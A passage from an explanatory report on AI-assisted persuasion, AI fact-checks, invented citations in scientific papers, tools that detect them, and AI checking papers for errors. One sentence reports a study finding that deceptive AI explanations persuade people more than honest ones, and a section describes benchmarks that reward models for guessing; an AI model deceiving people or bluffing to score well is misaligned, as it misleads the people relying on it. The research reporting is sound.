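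Fabricators don't need a leading model for this, either. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With this help, Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Most misinformation is static, and talking to an LLM moved opinion 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. But most published corrections are static too, and they also work. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by roughly 25%.

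### When the fact-check is wrong

AI fact-checks can make readers' judgement worse. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. They mainly measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 percentage points, while those from ChatGPT 3.5 had no significant effect.

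ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. But it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four of them false and was unsure about the rest. Belief in the four true headlines that it called false fell by about 13 points. Belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9 points, though there were only two of these. The human fact-checks had helped mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, so ChatGPT, which rarely confirmed them, was unlikely to help as much.

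In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowd workers difficult claims based on Wikipedia. Some saw an explanation from GPT-3.5-turbo, some saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia passages, and others saw only the claim.

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
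| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than people with no help. Overall, people with explanations were slightly less accurate than the AI, which was right 78% of the time. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance, but didn't make people more accurate than those who read the passages.

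The figures imply that, if people kept relying on the AI to the same extent, explanations would produce better judgements than passages whenever the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, people would be right about 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages. Better models therefore make it more reasonable to rely on explanations, at least when the AI's errors are ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate deception. In an experiment with 1,192 people, deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones (*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, 2024).

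Both GPT-3.5 studies are old, and newer systems do better. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) tested a chatbot set up for fact-checking, with live web search and no limit on follow-up questions. Unlike ChatGPT 3.5, it helped people tell true headlines from false ones, but its wrong verdicts still significantly changed their beliefs. A survey experiment in *@Grok Is This True?* found that replies from Grok and Perplexity changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when people knew a reply came from Grok, their reactions differed by political party.

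Readers' existing beliefs also limit what a correction can do. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) found that people who already accepted the scientific consensus on climate change considered ChatGPT's answers more credible. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) also found that prior beliefs biased reactions to an automated checker, but less so when people heard that it was 97% accurate. But Hopkins and colleagues found that the Republicans who were most convinced of election fraud changed their minds the most. People with extreme beliefs have further to move, but a conversation may also help by answering their own reasons.

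### Does anyone see the falsehoods?

All these experiments put the message in front of people. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that reaching people is the step that matters, and that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown. Misinformation was already cheap to produce and plentiful before LLMs, but it made up a small part of what most people read, and much of its audience was a small group who went looking for it. More articles would mostly compete for that group's attention, so lowering the cost of producing them would change little. Simon, Altay and Mercier were similarly sceptical that AI would do much harm by making misinformation more convincing or more personal.

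Attention limits persuasion. If a chatbot moves belief by 12 points but only one adult in 1,000 talks to it, the average change across the adult population is 0.012 points, and launching more chatbots that nobody opens won't increase it. Hackenburg and colleagues describe attention as a critical bottleneck for the same reason. Their participants were fairly willing to talk, averaging seven turns when they needed only two to be paid, but they had already signed up for a study.

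The same limit applies to corrections. Few people who believe a conspiracy theory will volunteer for eight minutes of counterarguments. When DeVerna and colleagues let people choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, about half opened nearly all of them and the other half opened very few. On X, requests for fact-checks made up only 7.6% of interactions with Grok and Perplexity.

Election experiments also measure persuasion but not reach. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election and in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That could matter in a close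 election if millions of undecided voters had such conversations, but the experiment can't show how many would.

Covert campaigns fit Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument fairly well. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used its Claude models to run more than 100 fake political personas on social media. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. The operators may have wanted steady contact more than viral posts. Anthropic did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

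The argument looks weaker during a war, when people badly want information and little of it is reliable. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), from a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, reports that the volume and reach of manipulated content were far greater in the 2026 war with Iran than in earlier conflicts. The AI-generated airport video from the June 2025 war had already drawn millions of views. The view count doesn't show how many people believed the video, and Simon, Altay and Mercier could reply that the war created the demand. But before image and video generators, a fabricator often had to find old footage that roughly fitted the story. Now anyone can produce the exact scene people are looking for within minutes, so supply matters more when demand suddenly rises.

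Claims that few people read can also spread through chatbots, because people ask chatbots questions and trust many of the answers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported on Pravda, a pro-Russian network that had published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone read them directly, and one of the network's English-language sites had about 1,000 visitors a month. But when NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about the network's false stories, the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later asked different questions and found a rate of only 5%, with most of the repeated stories on subjects where the chatbots could find few other sources.

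## How do invented citations get into the record, and can software catch them?

Readers of a scientific paper rarely look up its references. They assume that the authors have read the works they cite, and that a reviewer or editor would have noticed an invented citation, meaning a reference to a work that does not exist. Because of that trust, an invented citation can stay in a paper unnoticed. Software can find many of them, but they are still rare enough that most of the references it flags are real.

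### Why models invent references

An LLM learns to predict text, and references follow such regular patterns that a trained model can produce authors, a title, a journal and a year in the right style for almost any subject. A paper with exactly those details may not exist, unless the model has memorized a real reference or looks one up.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, linked errors in generating statements to errors in judging them. Suppose a model sees a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half picked at random from plausible false ones, and has to say which are valid. Any LLM can do this, because it assigns each statement a probability and can accept those above some threshold. A model that rarely generated false statements would have to give most of them low probabilities, so it would also be a good judge. It follows that a poor judge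 must often generate false statements. In simplified form, the result is

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share misjudged − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities fit its training data. For references, V/E is tiny, because plausible combinations of authors and titles vastly outnumber real papers. If δ is small too, a model that misjudges 10% of references will invent at least about 20% of the ones it generates.

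This applies to a model that judges from memory. A checker that can search a library catalogue may do much better than the model that wrote the reference.

Models make the most errors on rare facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. References seem to follow the same pattern. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an experiment in which an LLM invented 28% to 29% of its references on two less-studied mental health disorders, but only 6% on major depression.

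Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of each of 100 answers can expect ten points if it guesses and none if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues propose taking away points for wrong answers. With a three-point penalty, the same guesses would score 10 − 270 = −260 on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% sure.

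Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The measure excludes questions a model gets right, so a model that knows more can have a higher rate and still make fewer mistakes. It also tests general facts, not references. But the range from 4% to 59% suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce guessing.

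An invented reference gets into a paper only if an author accepts it and nobody else notices. Rao and colleagues summarise a survey from *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) in which 87% of researchers said they always check AI-generated citations. Yet 42% copied formatted references without checking them, and 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

### Two audits of millions of papers

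*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, 2026), a letter in *The Lancet*, audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers dated January 2023 to mid-February 2026 from PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles. It covered the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that points to the record of one publication. Software fetched each record and compared it with the reference. When the two did not match, the software filtered out formatting problems, partly with an LLM, and searched for the title in four databases. The audit counted a reference as fabricated if none of the databases had the title, and as an ordinary error if the title was real but the number was wrong.

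The audit found 4,046 invented citations in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and reached one in 277 by early 2026. Most affected papers had only one or two. However, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), 60% of the 30 references that the audit could check in one 2025 paper on urinary surgery were invented. Each fake reference fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as its authors.

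Topaz and colleagues could not determine who or what had invented the citations. LLMs are an obvious candidate, since the sharp rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with their help would have started to appear. But paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or poor manuscripts, may also have contributed.

Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and found the system's precision was 91%. Nobody measured its recall, which is probably low. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could find an invented citation only if it carried a wrong identifier. The audit left out 23% of references, including invented citations with no identifier.

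Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, instead searched by title for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. Three of the collections consist of preprints, which authors post online before peer review. The first search matched 95.1% of the references. After they removed non-academic sources and corrected badly extracted titles, 1.54% were still unmatched, and they searched for these on Google Scholar.

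Many of the remaining references were real works that the databases did not cover, so Zhao and colleagues estimated the total number of invented references rather than trying to identify each one. They measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before LLMs came into wide use, and attributed the excess to invention. For example, if 100 of every 10,000 references had no match in 2022 and 139 have none now, they would estimate that 39 of every 10,000 are invented.

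| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued after August, the four collections gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025. The estimate allows for software errors and gaps in the databases, as long as these stayed about the same. It would be too high if authors had begun to cite more obscure sources. But invented citations were more common in fields where abstracts showed more signs of LLM use, which supports Zhao and colleagues' explanation.

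The two audits disagree widely about how many invented citations are in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it gained twice as many in August 2025 alone as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years for their *Lancet* audit. In late 2025 the *Lancet* audit was finding about 51 invented citations per 10,000 papers. With an average of 39 references checked per paper, that is about 0.013% of references, or a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%. If the higher estimate is right, the *Lancet* audit missed around 95% of invented citations. Its finding that the problem is growing quickly is more reliable than its count.

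Existing safeguards stop few invented citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv passed moderation. Moderators don't check reference lists systematically, and they probably rejected most of the remaining papers with invented citations for other faults. Zhao and colleagues also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented citations remained. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because some references counted as invented are real works that weren't matched to a record, and no editor would have removed those.

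Once in print, an invented citation can make later checks harder. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. They had to accept a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so an invented paper could pass their check once enough authors had copied the citation.

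Invented citations are more common at some computing conferences than in biomedicine. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports them in nearly 300 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Rao and colleagues found that the share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

### From 17% to 0.14%

An audit can also greatly exaggerate the problem. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about LLMs could not be traced to any source. After a reader questioned the figures, İlter audited the same papers again in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The corrected version, from November, found that 0.14% of references were fabricated, about 1/120 of the original figure.

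The original software read the references from PDF files, where the spaces between words often disappear. It looked for DOIs, permanent codes that identify publications, but did not stop where a code ended. It would join a valid DOI to the word "URL" after it, fail to find the combination, and report the identifier as invented. It also appears to have mistaken pieces of tables and captions for references, and it extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers.

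These errors accounted for all 939 citations that the software had called phantoms; none was fabricated. The new audit automatically confirmed 652 as real works, and another 208 corresponded to no reference in the papers. The papers did contain 13 fabricated references, but the original software had flagged none of them, and nine were in papers from which it had extracted nothing. Its precision and recall for fabricated references were therefore both zero.

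For the new audit, İlter took the references from the papers' source files and recorded "not found" separately from "could not check". Software confirmed 8,645 of 9,281 references. Another 326 needed manual review, and 13 of these were fabricated. The rest were mostly real papers, some of them missing from the databases, or blog posts, theses and reports that the software had not recognised. At five minutes each, the 326 reviews would take 27 hours, or about two hours for each fabricated reference. İlter probably spent less time than that, because an AI assistant drafted the verdicts and 280 of them did not involve a separate search. But no second person checked the verdicts.

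İlter's 0.14% is well below Zhao and colleagues' 0.39% for arXiv, but it may not rule out the higher figure. İlter's margin of error, 0.08% to 0.25%, assumes that fabricated references occur independently, and 11 of the 13 came from two papers. With only 50 papers in the sample, one or two more like those would have changed the rate a lot. Zhao and colleagues also read some references from PDFs, but the errors this causes were present before LLMs, so their method subtracts most of them.

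### References stitched together from real ones

İlter calls nine of the 13 fabricated references "chimeric" because they combined details of real publications into one that does not exist. For example, one survey cited a paper called ContrastiveMix by Lin, Chen and Liu about understanding speech that mixes languages. The real ContrastiveMix is by Do, Lee and Hwang and is about searching for information across languages. Another reference gave the correct arXiv number for a well-known paper, Self-Refine, but invented the authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Software that checked only whether the number led to a paper would have accepted it.

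In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues found the same pattern in computing education research. They manually examined 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as invented, all from papers published in 2025 or 2026. Seventeen of the 30 had a real title but at least some false authors. A search by title alone, like Zhao and colleagues', would probably have accepted all 17. If such cases are as common elsewhere as in this small sample, the estimate of 146,932 is much too low, though Zhao and colleagues considered them relatively minor.

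Precise details can make a reference easier to refute. One of the 30 gave a real title from a 2023 conference, four wrong authors and the page numbers 974 to 980. No paper in that volume starts on page 974, so anyone with the table of contents could see that something was wrong. A reader with the right issue of *The Examiner* could refute the quotation from Swift in the same way. Refuting a reference with no page, volume or identifier takes a much longer search, and failing to find it might only mean the databases are incomplete.

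Chimeric references also make it hard to decide what to count as invented. Many cases fall between a mistake, such as a real title with one misspelled author, and an apparent invention, such as a real title credited to four people who didn't write the paper. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) distinguish 14 types of false reference in *HALLMARK*, a test of citation checkers, and note that conferences have not agreed on which to count. The choice affects which checker scores best.

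### Half the good references flagged

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of them bad and 71 good. The last two columns of the table apply each tool's results to a set of references in which 0.4% are invented, about the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | False flags per 1,000 references | Reviews per invented citation found |
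|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 505 | 131 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 477 | 128 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 393 | 113 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 743 | 257 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 281 | 130 |

RefChecker flagged 32 of 33 invented references, but it also flagged 36 of 71 real ones. If four of every 1,000 references were invented, RefChecker would, at those rates, flag about 3.9 of the invented ones and 505 of the 996 real ones. Someone would have to review about 131 flagged references to find one invented citation, compared with 250 if they checked every reference without a tool. HalRef flagged real references slightly more often than invented ones, so choosing references at random would have worked about as well.

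These figures are only illustrative, because the 104 references came from three documents, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 bad ones. With only 71 good references, RefChecker's false-positive rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Badalova and Mayr also counted references as "problematic" if they had the wrong publication venue or a broken DOI, so the test doesn't show how many purely invented references the tools would catch.

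The broad definition also requires a different base rate. CIDRAP reports that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error. If the tools are meant to find any error and 250 of 1,000 references have one, RefChecker would correctly flag about 242 references and wrongly flag 380, for a precision of 39%. Those flags might help a copy editor, but someone looking for invented papers would have to work through hundreds of ordinary mistakes.

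Kim and colleagues' test is much larger, with 2,526 references. Most are references from real machine-learning papers or altered versions of those references. The table shows results for some of the checkers on the main part of the test. The last column is again based on the assumption that 0.4% of references are invented.

| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | Reviews per invented citation found |
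|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5.0% | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15.4% | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16.1% | 45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41.1% | 123 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 47.8% | 124 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70.2% | 193 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 3.7% | 10 |

Database searches did not make GPT-5.1 more useful to a reviewer. It caught more false references but also flagged more real ones, because it tended to call a reference invented as soon as one database had no record of it. Each database has gaps, so a real paper is often missing from at least one. Fact-checkers that label a claim "refuted" because they found no evidence make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues suggest flagging a reference only if every source lacks it or its details contradict a record.

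Models without search often flag real papers as fake when the papers are newer than their training data. On such papers, GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 76%. Newer models usually did better, but their results were unstable. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test four months later, Claude Opus 4.7's false-positive rate had risen from 7% to 15%, although the model's name had not changed.

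The best result came from combining two checkers. Kim and colleagues' own program, bibtex-updater, compares references with databases by fixed rules and passes only the uncertain ones to an LLM. With this combination, a reviewer would need to check about ten flagged references for each invented citation. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper limit on performance, because they developed the program alongside the test. Most of the false references in the test were also artificial, so real ones might be harder or easier to catch.

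*Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a checker flagged 94 of 100 known invented citations from papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. That is good recall, but the test contained only invented citations, so it can't show whether the checker is usable. A program that flagged every reference, real or invented, would have scored 100.

If 0.4% of references are invented, a checker with RefChecker's recall must wrongly flag no more than about one real reference in 250 for at least half of its flags to be right. Software can raise far fewer false flags than that. Topaz and colleagues' audit had a precision of 91%, which implies about 364 false flags among 97.1 million references, or one in 267,000, but it probably missed most of the invented citations. None of these systems has shown that it can combine high recall with so few false flags on ordinary papers.

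False flags take much less work to clear if the author checks them. A paper with 45 references would get about 23 false flags at RefChecker's rate, or fewer than two at the rate of the best combination. An author who has read the cited works could clear each one in seconds, like the Norwegian reporters who check summaries of their own stories. An editor or reviewer would have to look up each flagged reference.

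### Checking links while writing

A model can also check references before anyone else sees them. Rao and colleagues found that 5% to 18% of the web addresses cited by LLMs with search did not work, depending on the model. To separate pages that had disappeared from pages that had probably never existed, they looked for old copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. They classified a broken address as invented if the archive had no copy, which was true of 3% to 13% of all addresses. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed.

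Longer reports were not more reliable. Google's deep research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited an average of 113 web addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them, the highest rate, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, and most of its dead links were to pages that had once existed. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not confirm this.

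They then gave three models an 83-line tool called urlhealth. It tries to open each address and, if the page does not exist, looks for an archived copy. The models could replace bad links before finishing their answers. On 435 questions, the share of confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The true rates are probably a little higher, because the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, usually when a website blocked automated visits. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of similar addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to each model's rate. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, benefited less from the tool because it sometimes repeated bad addresses that the tool had already rejected.

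Even so, this result is much better than the citation checkers'. Checking whether a page opens is easier than checking whether a paper exists, and a mistake matters less. If urlhealth wrongly rejects a good link, the model only has to find another source, but if an editor's software wrongly flags a reference, someone has to investigate what amounts to an accusation against the author.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

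An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not support the claim, so its link may still work. To find one, a checker has to get the source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. At ten minutes per reference, checking a paper with 45 references would take seven and a half hours.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 LLMs on research questions that required web searches. They checked whether each link in the answers worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim it was cited for. An LLM judged the last two. The table shows some of the results.

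| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Across the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the share that supported the claim ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who opens a few links to see whether they look right would therefore notice few problems.

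More searching made citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers think the models confuse facts from different sources when they have too many to combine. The figures for two calls probably come from few citations, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain.

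The scores may also be too harsh. A claim failed if the page contradicted it or did not mention it, or if the judge was unsure. The test also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence without one, including some the model may not have meant it to support. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they do not say how often it was still wrong.

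A claim with an unsupported citation may still be true, because a model can have good evidence and lose track of where it came from. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors through deep research systems, in which several agents search, take notes and pass them on. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the main agent, which puts the report together. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its material did not support. In the rest, the material contained the information, but the agent left out citations or relied on notes that had none.

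Agents that summarised one document at a time made far fewer mistakes, with errors in about 1% to 15% of their sentences. This is encouraging for automated checking, since a checker can also check one claim against one source at a time. The result fits the earlier finding that fact-checking systems do best when given the right document. But the checker needs the full text, and many journal articles are behind paywalls.

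False flags are a smaller problem when checking for unsupported citations, because these are so common in AI-written reports. Suppose a checker catches 80% of bad citations and wrongly flags 20% of good ones. If 450 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, it will correctly flag 360 and wrongly flag 110, so 77% of its flags will be right. If the same checker looked for invented citations, and 0.4% of citations were invented, fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

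Someone still has to correct the 360, either by finding a better source or by changing the claim. Preventing the errors while the report is being written would take less work. Hirsch and colleagues told the main agent not to use uncited information, and gave it passages from the original sources instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised the share of claims that their citations supported by about five percentage points, without making the reports worse.

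## Can AI find errors in papers as fast as AI adds papers?

AI can probably keep up with new papers in finding errors that a careful reader could spot on the page. An LLM can check the text of a scientific paper for less than a dollar. AI is also getting good at rerunning analyses when the authors share their data and code. It has done much less to speed up repeating experiments, which may be the only way to catch some of the most serious errors.

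### More papers, better prose

Combined submissions to the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, rose from 17,051 in 2020 to 19,463 in 2022 and 45,354 in 2025. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 73,900 for 2026. Some of this growth must come from AI's popularity as a subject.

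For this reason, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) left core AI research out of *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They used software to detect LLM-assisted abstracts among 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024, and compared authors who started using LLMs with similar authors who did not. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. If they worked the same hours as before, each paper took them 27% to 37% less time. These estimates could be too high, because someone writing more papers for other reasons has more chances to set off the detector. But the estimates also predate the models researchers use now.

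LLMs have also made writing style a less reliable shortcut for reviewers judging papers. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers written without LLMs, but a lower chance for LLM-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores at ICLR 2024. They worry that editors who can no longer judge papers by the writing will judge them by the authors' reputation.

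The research itself may have changed less than the number of papers. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looked at the vocabulary, range of topics and structure of papers, and found that language models have had only a limited effect so far.

Paper mills are growing much faster than honest science. A study reported in the New York Times (2025) found that the number of suspicious papers doubles every 1.5 years, while the total number of papers doubles every 15. If both trends continued, the suspicious share would double about every 20 months. Richardson (2025), the study's lead author, writes in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* that some editors collude with authors to publish problematic articles in bulk. Better error-detection software won't stop these editors from publishing such articles.

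AI can now write whole papers too. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) used it to generate 1,000 economics papers in four months, but could not afford to have experts review them all. Such papers are worth reviewing. Carnegie Mellon researchers found integrity problems in 114 of the 135 they sampled, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026).

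### Checks that need only arithmetic

Simple programs were finding errors in papers before LLMs could. The GRIM test, devised by Nick Brown and James Heathers, checks whether a reported mean is possible. Suppose 20 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 5, and the paper gives their mean as 3.48. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 answers has a mean of 3.48.

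With 20 answers, a mean can have only 20 of the 100 possible endings from .00 to .99, so a mean made up at random would fail the test four times out of five. With 100 answers or more, every ending is possible and the test is useless. A failure also doesn't show what went wrong. If 21 people had answered, a total of 73 would give a mean of 3.48, and the only mistake would be in the reported number of people.

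Another program, statcheck, recalculates p-values from the other statistics reported with them. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For example, a t statistic of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) has a p-value of about 0.07, so statcheck would flag a reported value of 0.03. That value may be a mistake, or it may come from testing for an effect in one direction only, which halves the p-value.

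These checks cost almost nothing and always give the same result for the same data, but they work only on a few kinds of numbers. Fabricators can also easily pass them on purpose. For example, someone who knows about GRIM can invent 20 answers and report their actual mean.

### What LLMs add

In 2025 LLMs were poor at finding serious errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers with 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them with a precision of 6.1%, so about 15 of every 16 flags matched no known error. The true precision may have been higher because the papers could contain errors nobody had recorded, as *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* notes.

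Running a model repeatedly finds more errors but also produces more false flags. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that lists ten problems per run and has a 10% chance of finding the critical one. Someone would have to read about 100 comments from ten runs to find one critical error. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) instead divides the paper by topic, uses more computing time on the hardest parts, and has a final agent remove duplicates and search the web for signs of hallucination.

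PAT found 26 of 29 mathematical errors from SPOT, while a single run of Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16. In one paper, the single run accepted a false claim, but PAT refuted it with a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. These results aren't comparable with o3's 21.1%, because Jayaram and colleagues used only part of SPOT and a more flexible grader. Newer models may also have seen the retraction notices in training.

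Many testers now plant errors in papers so that they know what a checker should find. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026). Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 in 30 preprints and compared 12 systems, including their own, Skepthical (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026). Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues planted 90 in copies of their own papers to test a checker built on GPT-5 (*To Err Is Human*, 2025). The table also includes Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's test on economics papers with one error each.

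| Test | Field | Best system | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-5 checker | 60% |
| Litvak | Psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | Skepthical | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81% |
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | Economics | Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% |

Human reviewers do worse. In controlled trials summarised in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers found between a quarter and a third of planted errors, and training helped little. The gap is large, although the comparison is rough because the human trials used different papers and errors.

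The 99% is up from about 30% for the best models 18 months earlier, and the cheapest way to catch half the errors costs about a ninetieth of what it did a year ago. But models caught a smaller share of errors when a paper contained more than one, as most papers seem to. Their confidence scores were also too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely skip.

Errors of omission are the hardest to find. Seven of Litvak's 100 errors were missed by every system, and he had made all seven by deleting something. From one paper, for example, he removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A reviewer would notice that deletion only if they knew the statement should be there.

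The share of errors caught depends heavily on the model. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked only for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. With detailed instructions, Gemini caught 37%. Two smaller models built to review papers caught less than 3%, even in machine learning, their own field. One of them was trained on about 79,000 real reviews and may have learned to sound like a reviewer without learning to find errors.

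A checker may also need to be forced to look things up. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could have downloaded the papers that the astrophysicists cited but never did, and it caught 27% of the errors about those papers. Skepthical, which always opens the cited papers, caught 47%.

### Half a dollar a paper

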